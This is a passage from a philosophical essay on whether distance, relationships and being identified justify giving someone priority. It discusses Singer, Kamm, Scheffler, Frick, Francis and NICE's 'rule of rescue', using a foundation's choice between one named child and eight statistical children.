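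Singer thought this needed little defence. He accepted that we can sometimes judge better what a person nearby needs and provide it more reliably. But relief workers could already direct a donation to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as the donor could help someone on her own block. In *Outsiders* (2004), he wrote that distance may affect how certain we can be that help will arrive, but that he knew of nobody who had disputed his claim about distance in itself.

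Frances Kamm had been disputing it for several years. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* describes the two cases she relies on. In both, a visitor to a foreign country is the only person who can save one of many drowning children, and she can do it by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that starts rescue equipment. In one case she is walking past the pond, and in the other the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the visitor's duty to help is stronger when she is beside the pond, and offers a tentative reason. Morality lets us give our own lives more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view, and perhaps anyone who uses that freedom also takes on a duty to look after what is connected with her, such as the area around her.

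Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, adds that a person can be near to or far from things other than the victim, such as the boat that the woman on holiday in Spain had in Norway. According to a review of her book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm argues that anyone who denies that distance matters must give up a range of common intuitions. For example, we tend to think that people have more responsibility for dealing with a threat that is close to them or to equipment they control.

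Kamm's argument starts from a claim about why people judge the two pond cases differently, and that claim seems to be false. When Nagel and Waldmann tested her cases, people did feel slightly more obliged beside the pond. But the difference came from how directly the visitor learned of the children's suffering, and distance had no effect once directness was held constant. This doesn't prove that distance is irrelevant, but it removes most of the evidence Kamm offered. It does little to weaken Singer's principle, which doesn't depend on why people neglect those far away.

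The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on special obligations gives a more theoretical reason for siding with Singer. Being on the riverbank when someone is drowning matters because it lets us help. If somebody farther away could save the drowning person by pushing a button, she would have the same duty. So being near gives a person no reason to help beyond what anyone equally able to help would have. Kamm could answer that this assumes what she denies, since her distant pond case is almost identical to the button case. But given the experiments, the burden of proof now seems to be on her.

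So if the named child moved to the hospital on the foundation's street, the move itself would give the staff no additional reason to pay for her, though it might make the results easier to check.

### Permission and duty

Relationships give people a different kind of reason to help. If my friend needs help, a wealthier stranger may be better able to provide it, but I have a reason to help that the stranger lacks. It is harder to say how strong that reason is, and whether it allows me to favour my friend or obliges me to.

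Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, separates permissions to be partial from duties to be partial. If a father is only permitted to favour his daughter, he may spend his savings on her or give them to a clinic that would do more good. If he has a duty to favour her, giving them to the clinic might wrong her. Someone could accept only one of these, both or neither. Lange thinks most people accept both, though most also think that partiality towards oneself is only ever permissible, so that you may keep the last seat in a lifeboat but don't have to.

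A duty to people close to us can also be stronger than a general duty in several ways. A mother may have a duty to risk her life to save her drowning child but not a drowning stranger. If a sister and a stranger both need help, the sister may come first even when the stranger's need is somewhat more urgent. Lange adds a more controversial possibility, that we may sometimes harm one person to provide something our own child badly needs, but not to provide it for a stranger's child.

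The Americans who preferred that John help his cousin seem to have held a weaker view, since they did not condemn him for helping the stranger instead.

### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) is the best-known attempt to say how far a permission extends. He worried that consequentialism lets people care for their own projects and relationships only in proportion to how much these matter impartially, but he did not want to license selfishness instead. One option he rejected was a "protected zone", in which a person must do the most good half of the time and may do anything in the other half. This would split her into a saint and an egoist, and would permit her to torture people in the egoist's half.

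Instead, Scheffler lets each person count her own interests M times as heavily as anyone else's. She may do what she prefers unless some alternative would be better overall and

loss to others from her preferred act > M × her own loss from the alternative

The left side is a net figure, so it subtracts whatever other people gain from her preferred act.

Suppose the father can spend his savings on his daughter's university fees or give them to a clinic. If he gives them away, his daughter loses 20 units of wellbeing and he loses 10, because he has planned for her education since she was born. If the clinic's patients would gain 60, giving is better overall by 30 units. If he pays the fees instead, the net loss to others is 60 − 20 = 40. With M at 5, the limit on that loss is 5 × 10 = 50, so he may pay the fees.

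| Patients' gain if he gives | Net loss to others if he pays the fees | Better overall | May he pay if M = 5? | May he pay if M = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | Paying the fees | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | Giving | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 80 | Giving | No | Yes |
| 150 | 130 | Giving | No | No |

Scheffler does not say how large M is, and he calls the mathematical precision artificial. Whatever the value of M, the rule multiplies only the father's own loss, so it protects his daughter only because he cares about her. Her 20 units count for no more than 20 units to a patient. If he did not care about her education, his loss and the limit would both be zero, and he would have to give the money away whenever that did more good.

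As a partial remedy, Scheffler suggests that people who voluntarily take on an obligation might ordinarily give up the freedom to put themselves before the person they owe it to. The father could then neglect the fees for the sake of the clinic, but not to buy himself a boat. Even with this addition, Scheffler's theory never requires anyone to help a child or a friend when something else would produce a better outcome.

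In the grant case, the rule does not permit the staff to fund the named child, because they would lose nothing themselves by funding the eight, so there is no loss to multiply by M. If the child were the director's niece, the director would have a loss to multiply. But the money would still belong to the foundation, and most foundations would ask the director to leave the decision to the others.

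Shelly Kagan objected that the rule counts losses regardless of who causes them. Most people think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to let us keep the money, it seems also to let a man kill his rich uncle for a $10,000 inheritance. In a later essay, Scheffler replied that preventing harm usually requires far more sacrifice than not causing it. Preventing starvation abroad could take most of what someone has, whereas not sending poisoned food there requires no sacrifice. He also considered adding a ban on harming others when this does not produce the best outcome. Some such ban seems necessary, because without it the rule would treat a father who declines to pay for another child's operation the same as one who gets that child struck off the waiting list to make room for his daughter.

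### Projects, relationships and people

Even a duty to favour one's child needs an explanation, and philosophers have offered three main ones. Bernard Williams appealed to a person's deepest projects, which help to give life its meaning. Raising a daughter is such a project for many fathers. This explains well why a father may favour his daughter, but it has difficulty explaining why he must. In Lange's example, someone who loves playing the drums may spend an evening on them instead of doing more good elsewhere. He would do nothing wrong if he gave them up, whereas a father who lost interest in his daughter would be doing something wrong. Defenders can reply that raising a child is a joint project, and that people who take part in joint projects may owe something to others. But then the father's duty seems to come mainly from his daughter's claim on him rather than from his project.

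On another view, the reason to give someone priority is the relationship itself, or its value. People usually talk this way, as when a man explains that he has to collect a woman from the airport because she is his mother. The view also explains why some relationships create no duties. A slave owes a master nothing because the relationship between them has no value. The philosopher Simon Keller objects that this view focuses on the wrong thing. If I save a drowning friend rather than a stranger, my reason should be that my friend would otherwise die, not that our friendship would end. Defenders of the view reply that valuing a friendship is largely a matter of caring about the friend.

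Keller thinks the reason lies in the needs and worth of the person we love. But every stranger has needs and worth too. A promising reply is that anyone's need gives us some reason to help, and a relationship makes that reason stronger. This preserves the idea that all people matter equally, though its defenders still have to explain why relationships strengthen our reasons. It also fits loyalty badly, because we have no general reason to be loyal to everyone, so there is no such reason for friendship to strengthen.

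Unlike Scheffler's rule, the intensifier view multiplies the daughter's claim itself. Suppose that fatherhood multiplied her claim by five, and that this settled what the father ought to do. Her 20 units would count as 100 against the patients' 60, so he would have a duty to pay the fees, even if he had grown tired of her. Systems built on the two views would be quite different, even if their designers described both as "giving extra weight to family".

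### One thought too many

Williams also objected to the reasoning that impartial theories call for. He imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality allows husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". She might reasonably hope that he would save her simply because she is his wife.

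Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, uses the case of the drowning wife against Immanuel Kant's requirement that we act only on principles that could hold for everyone in a similar position. Kantians can reply that the requirement identifies our duties in general and is not a procedure to work through in an emergency. Utilitarians can reply similarly with what *The Alienation Objection* calls sophisticated utilitarianism, which lets people act on motives other than producing the greatest good. Brogaard thinks the wife would still have a complaint, because she wanted her husband to see that he had to save her, not just that he was free to.

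That complaint seems fair, but Williams's example shows more about motives than about what justifies them. A man can save his wife without hesitating and later ask whether husbands should generally do so.

Brogaard also argues that some duties to intimates do not derive from general ones. Xander owns two identical cars. He promises to lend one to his wife, Cordelia, and the other to his building contractor, who have equally essential meetings the next day in opposite directions. Then somebody steals one of the cars. Brogaard argues that his promise to Cordelia excuses him from lending the remaining car to the contractor, but his promise to the contractor would not excuse him from lending it to Cordelia. The promises are the same, so the marriage must make the difference.

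Closeness might justify priority only indirectly, however. John Stuart Mill observed that few things hurt people more than being let down, when they need help, by someone they have always relied on. If Cordelia would be hurt more than the contractor, a general duty to avoid causing pain could explain why she gets the car. The example would be more convincing if Cordelia cared less about the broken promise than the contractor did.

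### The people bound and the people left out

Scheffler has discussed two objections to special obligations. One, the voluntarist objection, is that it seems unfair to burden people with extra duties because of their parents or country of birth, which nobody chooses.

One reply is that people have agreed to more than they realise. John Locke argued that anyone who lives under a government and enjoys its protection tacitly consents to obey it. But silence counts as consent only if people know their consent is in question and can refuse without great hardship, and few citizens can easily leave their country. The reply works better for parents, since most of them chose to have children or to raise the ones they had. Philosophers still disagree about what creates a parent's duty. David Archard traces it to causing the child to exist, and concludes that a parent could fulfil it by finding good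 adoptive parents. Others think the duty begins only when someone takes on the role of parent.

Another reply is that a role can bind us without our agreement if it is worthwhile. In the encyclopedia's imaginary example, neighbours on the west side of town start a monthly book discussion and declare every resident a member. However good the group is, a resident who never joined does not seem to owe it her attendance, so being worthwhile is not enough to make a role binding. It may be better to accept that some duties are unchosen, as almost everyone does for rescuing a drowning stranger, and to ask what makes a mother different from a reading group. One difference is that a mother has probably spent years caring for her child, while the neighbours have done nothing comparable for the resident.

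The distributive objection is that giving priority to people we are close to disadvantages those outside the relationship. Lange imagines a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe one another the same. Then A and B become friends. They now have the pleasure of the friendship, and each also has a special claim on the other's help. C loses favours that A and B might otherwise have done, and comes last whenever they cannot help everyone. The friends' duties to each other may sometimes even override what they owe C. Priority of this kind therefore gives more help to people who already have good relationships and less to those who are lonely or poor.

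Defenders of giving friends priority reply that when A befriends B, A still owes C, a stranger, everything A owed before, and owes B more. This works if duties to strangers are limited and A can meet both sets of duties, but not if A has one dose of medicine and both B and C need it. Defenders also point out that friends share the burdens of helping each other as well as the benefits. But when the friends are rich, both the burdens and the benefits stay among rich people, and C is no better off.

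The voluntarist objection applies only to duties, because a permission puts no burden on the person who has it. The distributive objection also applies to permissions, since C goes without whether A had to favour B or merely chose to. It seems weaker against parents who favour their children than against citizens of rich countries who favour each other. Most children have someone who puts them first, so most benefit from the general practice of parental care, although orphans lose out. People born in poor countries have no similar benefit to make up for their disadvantage.

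The burden on outsiders also depends on how much we owe the people close to us. Brogaard discusses the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl accidentally stabs a man called Mustapha and begs his best friend, Dave, not to call the police. Dave squeezes the body into another person's coffin and later lies to Mustapha's wife and son. Brogaard thinks Dave has not failed as a friend, even if his duties to others were weightier. One can agree and still think he should have called the police, since no plausible account makes special obligations outweigh other duties in every case.

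### Partiality for the sake of results

Consequentialists can recommend much the same behaviour without accepting any special obligations. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that people usually do more good by looking after themselves and those close to them, because they know these people's needs better and have more opportunities to meet them. Affection also gives people energy for helping that they would otherwise lack. Sidgwick thought that if they suppressed it, little would remain to counter self-love, and a wider benevolence would have little to grow from. And since everyone expects parents and friends to be partial, parents and friends who are impartial cause pain.

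*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) took this further, arguing that people who calculated the good of every act could hardly love anyone, and that loving relationships are among the best things in life. A "sophisticated consequentialist" therefore develops lasting dispositions to favour friends and family. She accepts that these will sometimes lead her to do less good than she could, because a life with them produces more good overall.

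Defenders of genuine special obligations object that the relationship still counts for nothing in itself. If I can give my friend ten units of benefit or a stranger eleven, and nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist who judges each act by its results must say I ought to help the stranger. The same problem arises if consequentialists treat people's care for their own friends as good in itself, because I might do more for friendship in general by supporting your friendships and neglecting mine.

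On Railton's version, a woman who helps her friend when doing so makes the overall outcome slightly worse acts from a disposition she was right to develop, but still does wrong. Richard Arneson points out that this involves no contradiction, but it is odd, because most people do not think of friendship as a regular source of blameless wrongdoing. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem is not only about motives, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. If I would end our friendship as soon as it stopped being part of the best life I could lead, you might doubt that I was your friend.

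These objections show that the consequentialist account conflicts with what most people believe about friendship, but not that most people are right. In practice, the two accounts would usually lead to the same advice for the father, and Chappell and Meissner call it a tricky empirical question how partial a utilitarian should be. The accounts lead to different conclusions when the facts change. Sidgwick's argument depends on people knowing most about those near them and tiring without affection to sustain them. An AI adviser has no such affections and may know as much about the clinic as about the daughter, so the argument would support partiality by the father but not by the adviser.

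### Whether evolution discredits the preference

Singer and Joshua Greene, one of the psychologists behind the veil-of-ignorance experiments, think the origin of these feelings is a reason to distrust them. For most of human history people could save only those in front of them, who were mostly relatives or members of the same small group. Our emotions therefore respond strongly to a child in a pond and weakly to one on another continent. On this view the difference is an accident of our past and is not evidence of what we owe either child. A similar argument applies to families. Parents who protected their children left more descendants, so we would feel bound to put our children first even if we had no duty to.

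*Singer vs Kamm on Distance* explains that arguments of this kind combine facts about why people make a judgement with claims about which factors are morally relevant. The philosopher Selim Berker replied to Singer and Greene that the conclusion rests entirely on the moral claims, which science cannot supply. Psychologists may discover that a feeling responds to nearness, but only a moral argument can establish that nearness doesn't matter, and once we have that argument we no longer need the psychology.

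Berker's reply has different implications for different kinds of closeness. There is a good independent case that physical distance is irrelevant, so the evolutionary story would at most explain why some people feel otherwise. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments suggest that distance alone may not even produce that feeling. But whether parenthood is irrelevant is still in dispute, and anyone who assumes it is irrelevant has already rejected the father's reason before mentioning evolution.

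Singer and Greene could drop that assumption and argue only that evolution would have produced the belief whether it was true or false. But natural selection may also explain why we accept basic rules of logic, and we don't doubt those. Berker adds that the argument would equally cast doubt on the moral feelings behind consequentialism, such as concern for suffering. Singer replies that impartial concern comes from reasoning, since each of us can see that our own good is no more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. That may be so, but a philosopher who defends parental duties after weighing both objections to them has also used reasoning.

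The evolutionary explanation also fits people's considered views less well than it first seems. If concern for one's children were only a means of spreading genes, we might expect people to conclude on reflection that adoptive parents owe their children less than biological parents do, but hardly anyone does. This isn't decisive, because evolution can also favour loyalty to people who are likely to return it. Still, on reflection, people seem to defend relationships of care more than biological ties.

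### Child, friend, compatriot and passer-by

The views agree more about particular cases than about theory.

| Who is close | Partiality justified by results | Scheffler's permission | Duties that must be voluntary | Duties from valuable relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's child | Usually | Yes, up to a limit | Yes, if the parent took on the role | Yes |
| A friend | Often | Yes, up to a limit | Yes, through commitments built up over time | Yes |
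| A compatriot | Sometimes | Rarely, since the helper usually loses little | Not for most people born in the country | Disputed |
| Someone merely nearby | Only if nearness makes help more effective | No | No | No |

These views all give the most protection to favouring one's own child, but for different reasons and within different limits. All of them would require a parent to disappoint her child slightly if doing so would save many strangers. Sidgwick would probably allow her much less partiality than Scheffler would, depending on the size of M, the extra weight Scheffler lets people give their own concerns. A defender of parental duties might allow her the most.

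The case for favouring friends is nearly as strong. Friends rarely make a formal agreement, but they make a long series of choices that even a voluntarist can treat as a commitment. The case for favouring cousins is more doubtful. A cousin John has not spoken to in years has little claim on him as a friend, and it is hard to see what kinship adds unless it is valuable in itself or other relatives expect something of John.

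Philosophers disagree most about whether we may favour compatriots. Some argue that people who share institutions have special duties to each other. Others see national loyalty as narrow-minded and an obstacle to global justice, and Paul Gomberg has argued that it is no easier to justify than racism. Others count the global economy as a shared association too, which would give foreigners some of the same claims as compatriots. A government may have good reason to put its own citizens first, because they pay its taxes and live under its laws. It is less clear that this gives a private donor a reason to prefer a sick child in her own country to an equally sick child abroad.

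If the lower offers in the American replication came from penalising Russian children, even a strong duty to compatriots would not justify them. Lange notes that some philosophers think we may give less weight to our adversaries, such as somebody who has been rude for no reason. That permission would not cover sick Russian children, who have wronged nobody.

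## Whether being identified can justify giving priority

The named child is a stranger to the foundation's staff and to the raters, so the only possible reason to put her ahead of the eight is that she is identified. Several philosophers think being identified can be a reason to give someone priority, though they disagree about why.

### Alice and four others

Żuradzki isolates the question with a case in which either choice saves one person. Alice, Barbara, Cecilia, Dorothea and Eva are in danger, and you have no relationship with any of them. If you do nothing, Alice and one of the other four will die. You can save Alice or that other woman, but not both.

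The case combines the levels of identification that Żuradzki distinguishes. You know who Alice is before you choose. If you save her, you learn afterwards which of the other four died. If you save the other woman instead, all four will be alive, and you may never find out which of them you saved. She may have been the only one with a certain gene that nobody can test for, or the danger may have been pure chance, in which case there is no fact about who would have died.

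The eight children in the grant case are unknowable for one of these last two reasons. Even after the prevention programme has run, nobody will be able to say which eight it saved.

Anyone who judges acts only by their results will be indifferent between saving Alice and saving the other woman, and will fund the programme because it would save eight people rather than one. To defend priority for identified people, we need to show that something matters besides the number of survivors.

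### What each person could complain of

The most developed defence of giving priority to identified people comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Roughly, the theory is that an act is right if we could justify it to each affected person individually. Under it, many people's small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's large one, so we should save one life rather than spare any number of other people a headache.

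Contractualists disagree about what people can complain of when there is only a risk of harm. On the ex post view, we give full weight to the complaint of whoever will end up worst off. On the ex ante view, we look at each person's prospects beforehand, so someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying has a complaint only a thousandth as strong as that of someone sure to die. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* in order to criticise that view. A virus will kill a million children unless we choose one of three vaccines.

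| Vaccine | What it does |
|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child lives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Risky | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Genotype | 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 known children with a certain genotype die |

The risky vaccine and the genotype vaccine will each leave about 1,000 children dead. On the ex post view, they are equally good and the paralysing vaccine is better than both. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose that for Ann, one of the million children, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child. If we choose the risky vaccine, we can tell each child, whatever happens, that we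 did what was best for them given what we knew, but we couldn't say this to the 1,000 children whom the genotype vaccine will not help. Frick therefore ranks the risky vaccine first, the paralysing one second and the genotype one last.

He applies the same reasoning to rescues. A cave-in has trapped a miner called Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Jones can complain of certain death, but each of the others only of two extra percentage points of risk. By this reasoning, we should rescue Jones, because nobody else's complaint is as strong as his and we may not add the others together.

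Suppose the foundation's prevention programme covers 8,000 children, each of whom has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying without it. On the ex ante view, the named child has by far the strongest complaint, so the foundation should pay for her treatment. But she would still have the strongest complaint if the programme covered eight million children and saved 8,000. Frick accepts that his view goes too far in this case. He adds a separate reason to improve people's wellbeing, which can outweigh the strongest complaint when enough lives are at stake. He doesn't say how many lives are enough, so it's unclear whether his full theory favours the eight children the programme would save.

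Rüger calls this addition ad hoc, since ex post contractualists could patch their own theory in the same way. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) is more favourable to the ex ante view, arguing that it fits many intuitions about cases where saving the most people conflicts with saving those most at risk, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

### When nobody knows who is in the box

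Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what we happen to know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones. The heavy glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will disfigure the 25 people inside and reduce each hostage's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, everyone dies.

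When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist will save her, because 25 minor complaints can't outweigh a complaint against death. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each can expect about 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

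By the same arithmetic, the ex ante view would also protect the person in the ordinary box if there were 20 hostages but sacrifice that person if there were 22, even though each of the others would suffer the same injury in both cases. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid.

Frick could reply that all 26 hostages would vote for this choice if asked. That is a good reply, and the case seems less damaging than Rüger suggests. But it still means that Zeta's protection in the first version depended on the glass being transparent.

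Żuradzki makes a similar objection about the cost of information. Suppose a blood test could show which eight of the 8,000 children will die without the programme. If the test is cheap, then on the ex ante view there are eight complaints against certain death, each as strong as the named child's, and most contractualists would save the eight. If the test is too expensive, there are 8,000 tiny complaints instead, and the view favours saving the named child. It's hard to believe that which children the foundation ought to save depends on the price of a blood test.

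In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka proposes that we discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by each particular person's chance of suffering it. Without the programme, it is more than 99.9% likely that at least one of the 8,000 children will die, so the discount is tiny. Otsuka thinks this holds even if there is no fact about who the victim would have been.

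Frick objects that this combines the complaints of different people in different possible worlds. If Eva dies in an accident, he asks, why should her complaint be stronger because somebody else would probably have died if she had survived? Rüger answers that adding up risks of death is unlike adding up headaches. Nobody suffers a million headaches at once, but the risks to the miners can result in one of them dying. This seems right, and it removes much of the motive for refusing to add the risks together.

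There are also intermediate views. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, discounts complaints only by objective risk, meaning chances that exist in the world and not just in our knowledge of it. On that view, making the boxes opaque changes nothing, because Zeta is in the ordinary box whether or not anyone can see her. But the foundation would then have to know whether objective chance determines which children fall ill or their genes have already settled it. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

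### Sharing out chances of survival

Norman Daniels defended giving priority to identified people on grounds of fairness in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012). According to Żuradzki, he argued that fairness gives you a reason to help the person whose prospects are worst, so it matters how concentrated a risk is. Alice will certainly die if you don't help her, but each of the other four has a 75% chance of surviving without your help. The reason to help Alice would be stronger if the other risk were spread over 100 women, each with a 1% chance of dying.

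Caspar Hare, who defends identified people in another way, objects that people need to live, not to have had a chance of living. Someone who dies is hardly better off because her odds were good. Żuradzki adds that fairness in chances can favour unidentified people. Suppose Anthony and four other men will all die if you do nothing. You can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but you can't predict which of the four it would be. Saving Anthony makes his survival certain and leaves the others no chance, whereas the alternative gives each of the four a 25% chance, which seems fairer. Daniels could accept this, but then he would be defending people with poor prospects, whether or not anyone can identify them.

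Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* gives a more general version of the argument. A pair of shoes is worth more to someone who has none than to someone who has three pairs. Stefánsson argues that, similarly, raising a person's chance of survival usually does more moral good when that chance is low than when it is already high. This would explain why we should toss a coin when two patients need the only available kidney, since giving each patient an even chance is worth more than guaranteeing the kidney to one. It would also explain why we should rescue a trapped miner rather than make a mine slightly safer for 100 others, if each option saves about one life on average.

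The number of statistical lives that one identified life could outweigh depends on how quickly extra chances of survival lose value as a person's chance rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Raising the named child's chance from zero to certainty is then worth 1. Raising the chances of 8,000 children from 99.9% to certainty would save eight lives on average. It is worth 8,000 × (1 − √0.999), or about 4, which is still more than the value of saving the named child.

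Favouring the named child would require a much more extreme curve. If the value is still some power of the chance, the step from no chance to an even chance would have to provide more than 90% of the value of certain survival. Stefánsson also suggests that extra chances may become more valuable again when people are very close to certain survival. The 8,000 children already have a 99.9% chance, so this would strengthen the case for the programme. He also accepts that other moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved, can outweigh the value of spreading chances.

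### Saving nobody in particular

Hare's own defence, in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), depends on there being no fact about whom you would save. Hare begins by observing that when we do wrong, we often wrong a particular person. If I ignore your SOS, I wrong you. It is harder to say whom a donor wrongs by not giving to charity if nothing settles who would have benefited.

Suppose pure chance decides which of Alice's four companions is in danger. If you save that woman, you can't truthfully say of Barbara, or any of the other three, that she would have died without you. You have only raised each companion's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. If you save Alice, you do something very good for one particular person. Each choice is also very bad for one person, the woman who dies. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to do something very good for one person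 than something fairly good for each of four. He also thinks it is better to spread bad effects than to concentrate them.

Żuradzki finds it arbitrary that the right choice should depend on whether the danger comes from chance or from an undetected gene, when the women are in equal need either way. Even if Hare's argument succeeded, it would give little reason to favour the named child, because he says our obligation to two statistical people is stronger than our obligation to one identified person. Being identified would then only break ties, which is roughly how Erlandsson's participants treated it when they chose between medical projects.

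### Eight million small risks

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) describes a choice in which everyone is known by name. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. You can remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 8,000,000 / 10,000 = 800 lives on average, so anyone who only adds up expected deaths will choose the New Yorkers.

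Francis assumes a more restrictive view on which many lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. On this view, a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the claims that count on each side and satisfy those on the side with the larger total.

The ex ante view discounts each New Yorker's claim to one ten-thousandth of a claim against death. The claim is then as weak as one against a trivial harm, so it doesn't count against the Texans' claims. The ex post view usually protects unknown victims when somebody is almost sure to die. But here there is a 99.99% chance that none of the New Yorkers will die, so on many versions of the view their claims are also too small to count. Otsuka's version may be an exception, since he favours preventing the greatest expected harm. Both views can therefore support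 saving the 100 Texans.

Francis rejects both. He argues against the ex ante view with a case in which a lottery is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and you can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker's risk is one in 10,000, so the ex ante view implies that you should save Ted. With a large enough population, it would imply that you should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives. Frick's separate reason to improve wellbeing could prevent this result, but Francis replies that a good account of that reason would make the ex ante part unnecessary.

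His objection to the ex post view uses another lottery. Each of 99 million people holds one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die, so on the ex post view the broken fingers don't count and you must stop the lottery. But suppose only one person, Bill, holds a ticket. Then you may surely prevent the broken fingers, just as you may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. Yet on the ex post view, whether the broken fingers count against his claim depends on how many other people are in danger, so the view fails to compare people one at a time.

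Francis can now settle the original choice. The New Yorkers' claims must count against Ted's, or we would have to let 800 people die to save him. Whether a person's claim counts shouldn't depend on how many others share the danger, or on whether they would all die together. So the New Yorkers' claims also count when there is a small chance that all eight million will die, and the 800 expected deaths outweigh the 100.

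He makes this consistent by separating different senses in which a claim can be strong. Whether a claim still counts when compared with a stronger one depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened. How much the claim adds to the total, and whether it can stop weaker claims from counting, depends on the harm multiplied by its probability. Each New Yorker's claim counts because death is at stake, but it adds only one ten-thousandth of a death to the total. In the grant case, the 8,000 children's claims add up to eight deaths against one.

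One objection to this view is that it may imply we should prevent migraines for everyone in Texas rather than save one randomly chosen Californian from being killed, because no Californian has a strong enough claim to make the Texans' claims irrelevant. Joe Horton thinks no acceptable theory can imply this while also forbidding us to let a known person die to prevent migraines. Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it's far from obvious that we should stop making them. We would be more inclined to stop if the factories were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Francis thus gives identified people some priority when the alternative is trivial benefits to others, but none when the choice is between lives.

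Francis also admits that it isn't always clear who faces which risk. Suppose a virus will kill Superman, who is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and you have no idea which. You could say that one man faces certain death or that two men each face a 50% risk, and the ex ante view gives different advice depending on which description you use. Francis would use each person's own assessment of their risk when everyone has the same information, but he leaves open what to do when they don't.

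### The rule of rescue

Health officials call the urge to save identified people the "rule of rescue". In 2010 the Chilean government spent between $10 million and $20 million rescuing 33 trapped miners. In the 1980s Oregon refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, and his death drew national attention. The state was moving money from patients like him to services such as prenatal care for poor women, where no one could identify in advance who would benefit.

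The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, says in *Our principles* that it cannot apply the rule, which it describes as the desire to help an identifiable person in danger "no matter how much it costs". The reason is opportunity cost, since money spent on one patient is no longer available to others, including people who are "not known and not represented" when NICE makes its decision.

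NICE's Citizens Council, a group of members of the public who advised it, was less strict. In its report *Rule of rescue*, the council replaced the phrase "rule of rescue" with "exceptional case" because people understood the original in too many ways. Only six of the 27 members opposed all exceptional treatment.

NICE does make exceptions. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, reports that NICE normally accepted a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. It effectively allowed £50,000 for treatments that gave at least three more months to patients expected to live less than two years, and between £100,000 and £300,000 for some very rare diseases. These rules favour people with certain conditions rather than particular individuals, so someone who will receive a terminal diagnosis next year benefits as much as a patient whose photograph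 is in the newspaper today.

Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about identified and statistical victims, so officials must decide without a conclusive argument. He and James Sabin had already proposed that, in such cases, officials should publish their decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals. NICE adopted this approach in its earlier statement of principles. Charlton found that the 2020 replacement devoted 45% of its text to procedure, compared with 15% in the 2008 edition, and said little about the higher cost limits. It is harder to check whether a procedure is fair when officials leave out some of the grounds for their decisions.

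Disagreement seems reasonable in Alice's case, or when the numbers are close, but it is much harder to find a reason for choosing one child over eight others.

### What a name adds

Suppose the foundation received names and photographs for all 8,000 children in the prevention programme. Nobody's risk would change, so none of these arguments would lead to a different conclusion. Francis's New Yorkers are all known by name, but on the ex ante view this does not strengthen their claims.

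Suppose instead that the foundation lost the named child's photograph and knew only that the patient in a certain hospital bed would die without treatment. Her complaint against being left to die would be just as strong, and her chance of survival would be just as low. As Rüger points out, Frick's argument favours Jones because he has the strongest claim, not because we know who he is. Żuradzki asks what kind of knowledge could matter in itself. A surname or an identity number seems meaningless, and it would be strange if seeing someone's face gave a public official a reason that seeing her finger did not.

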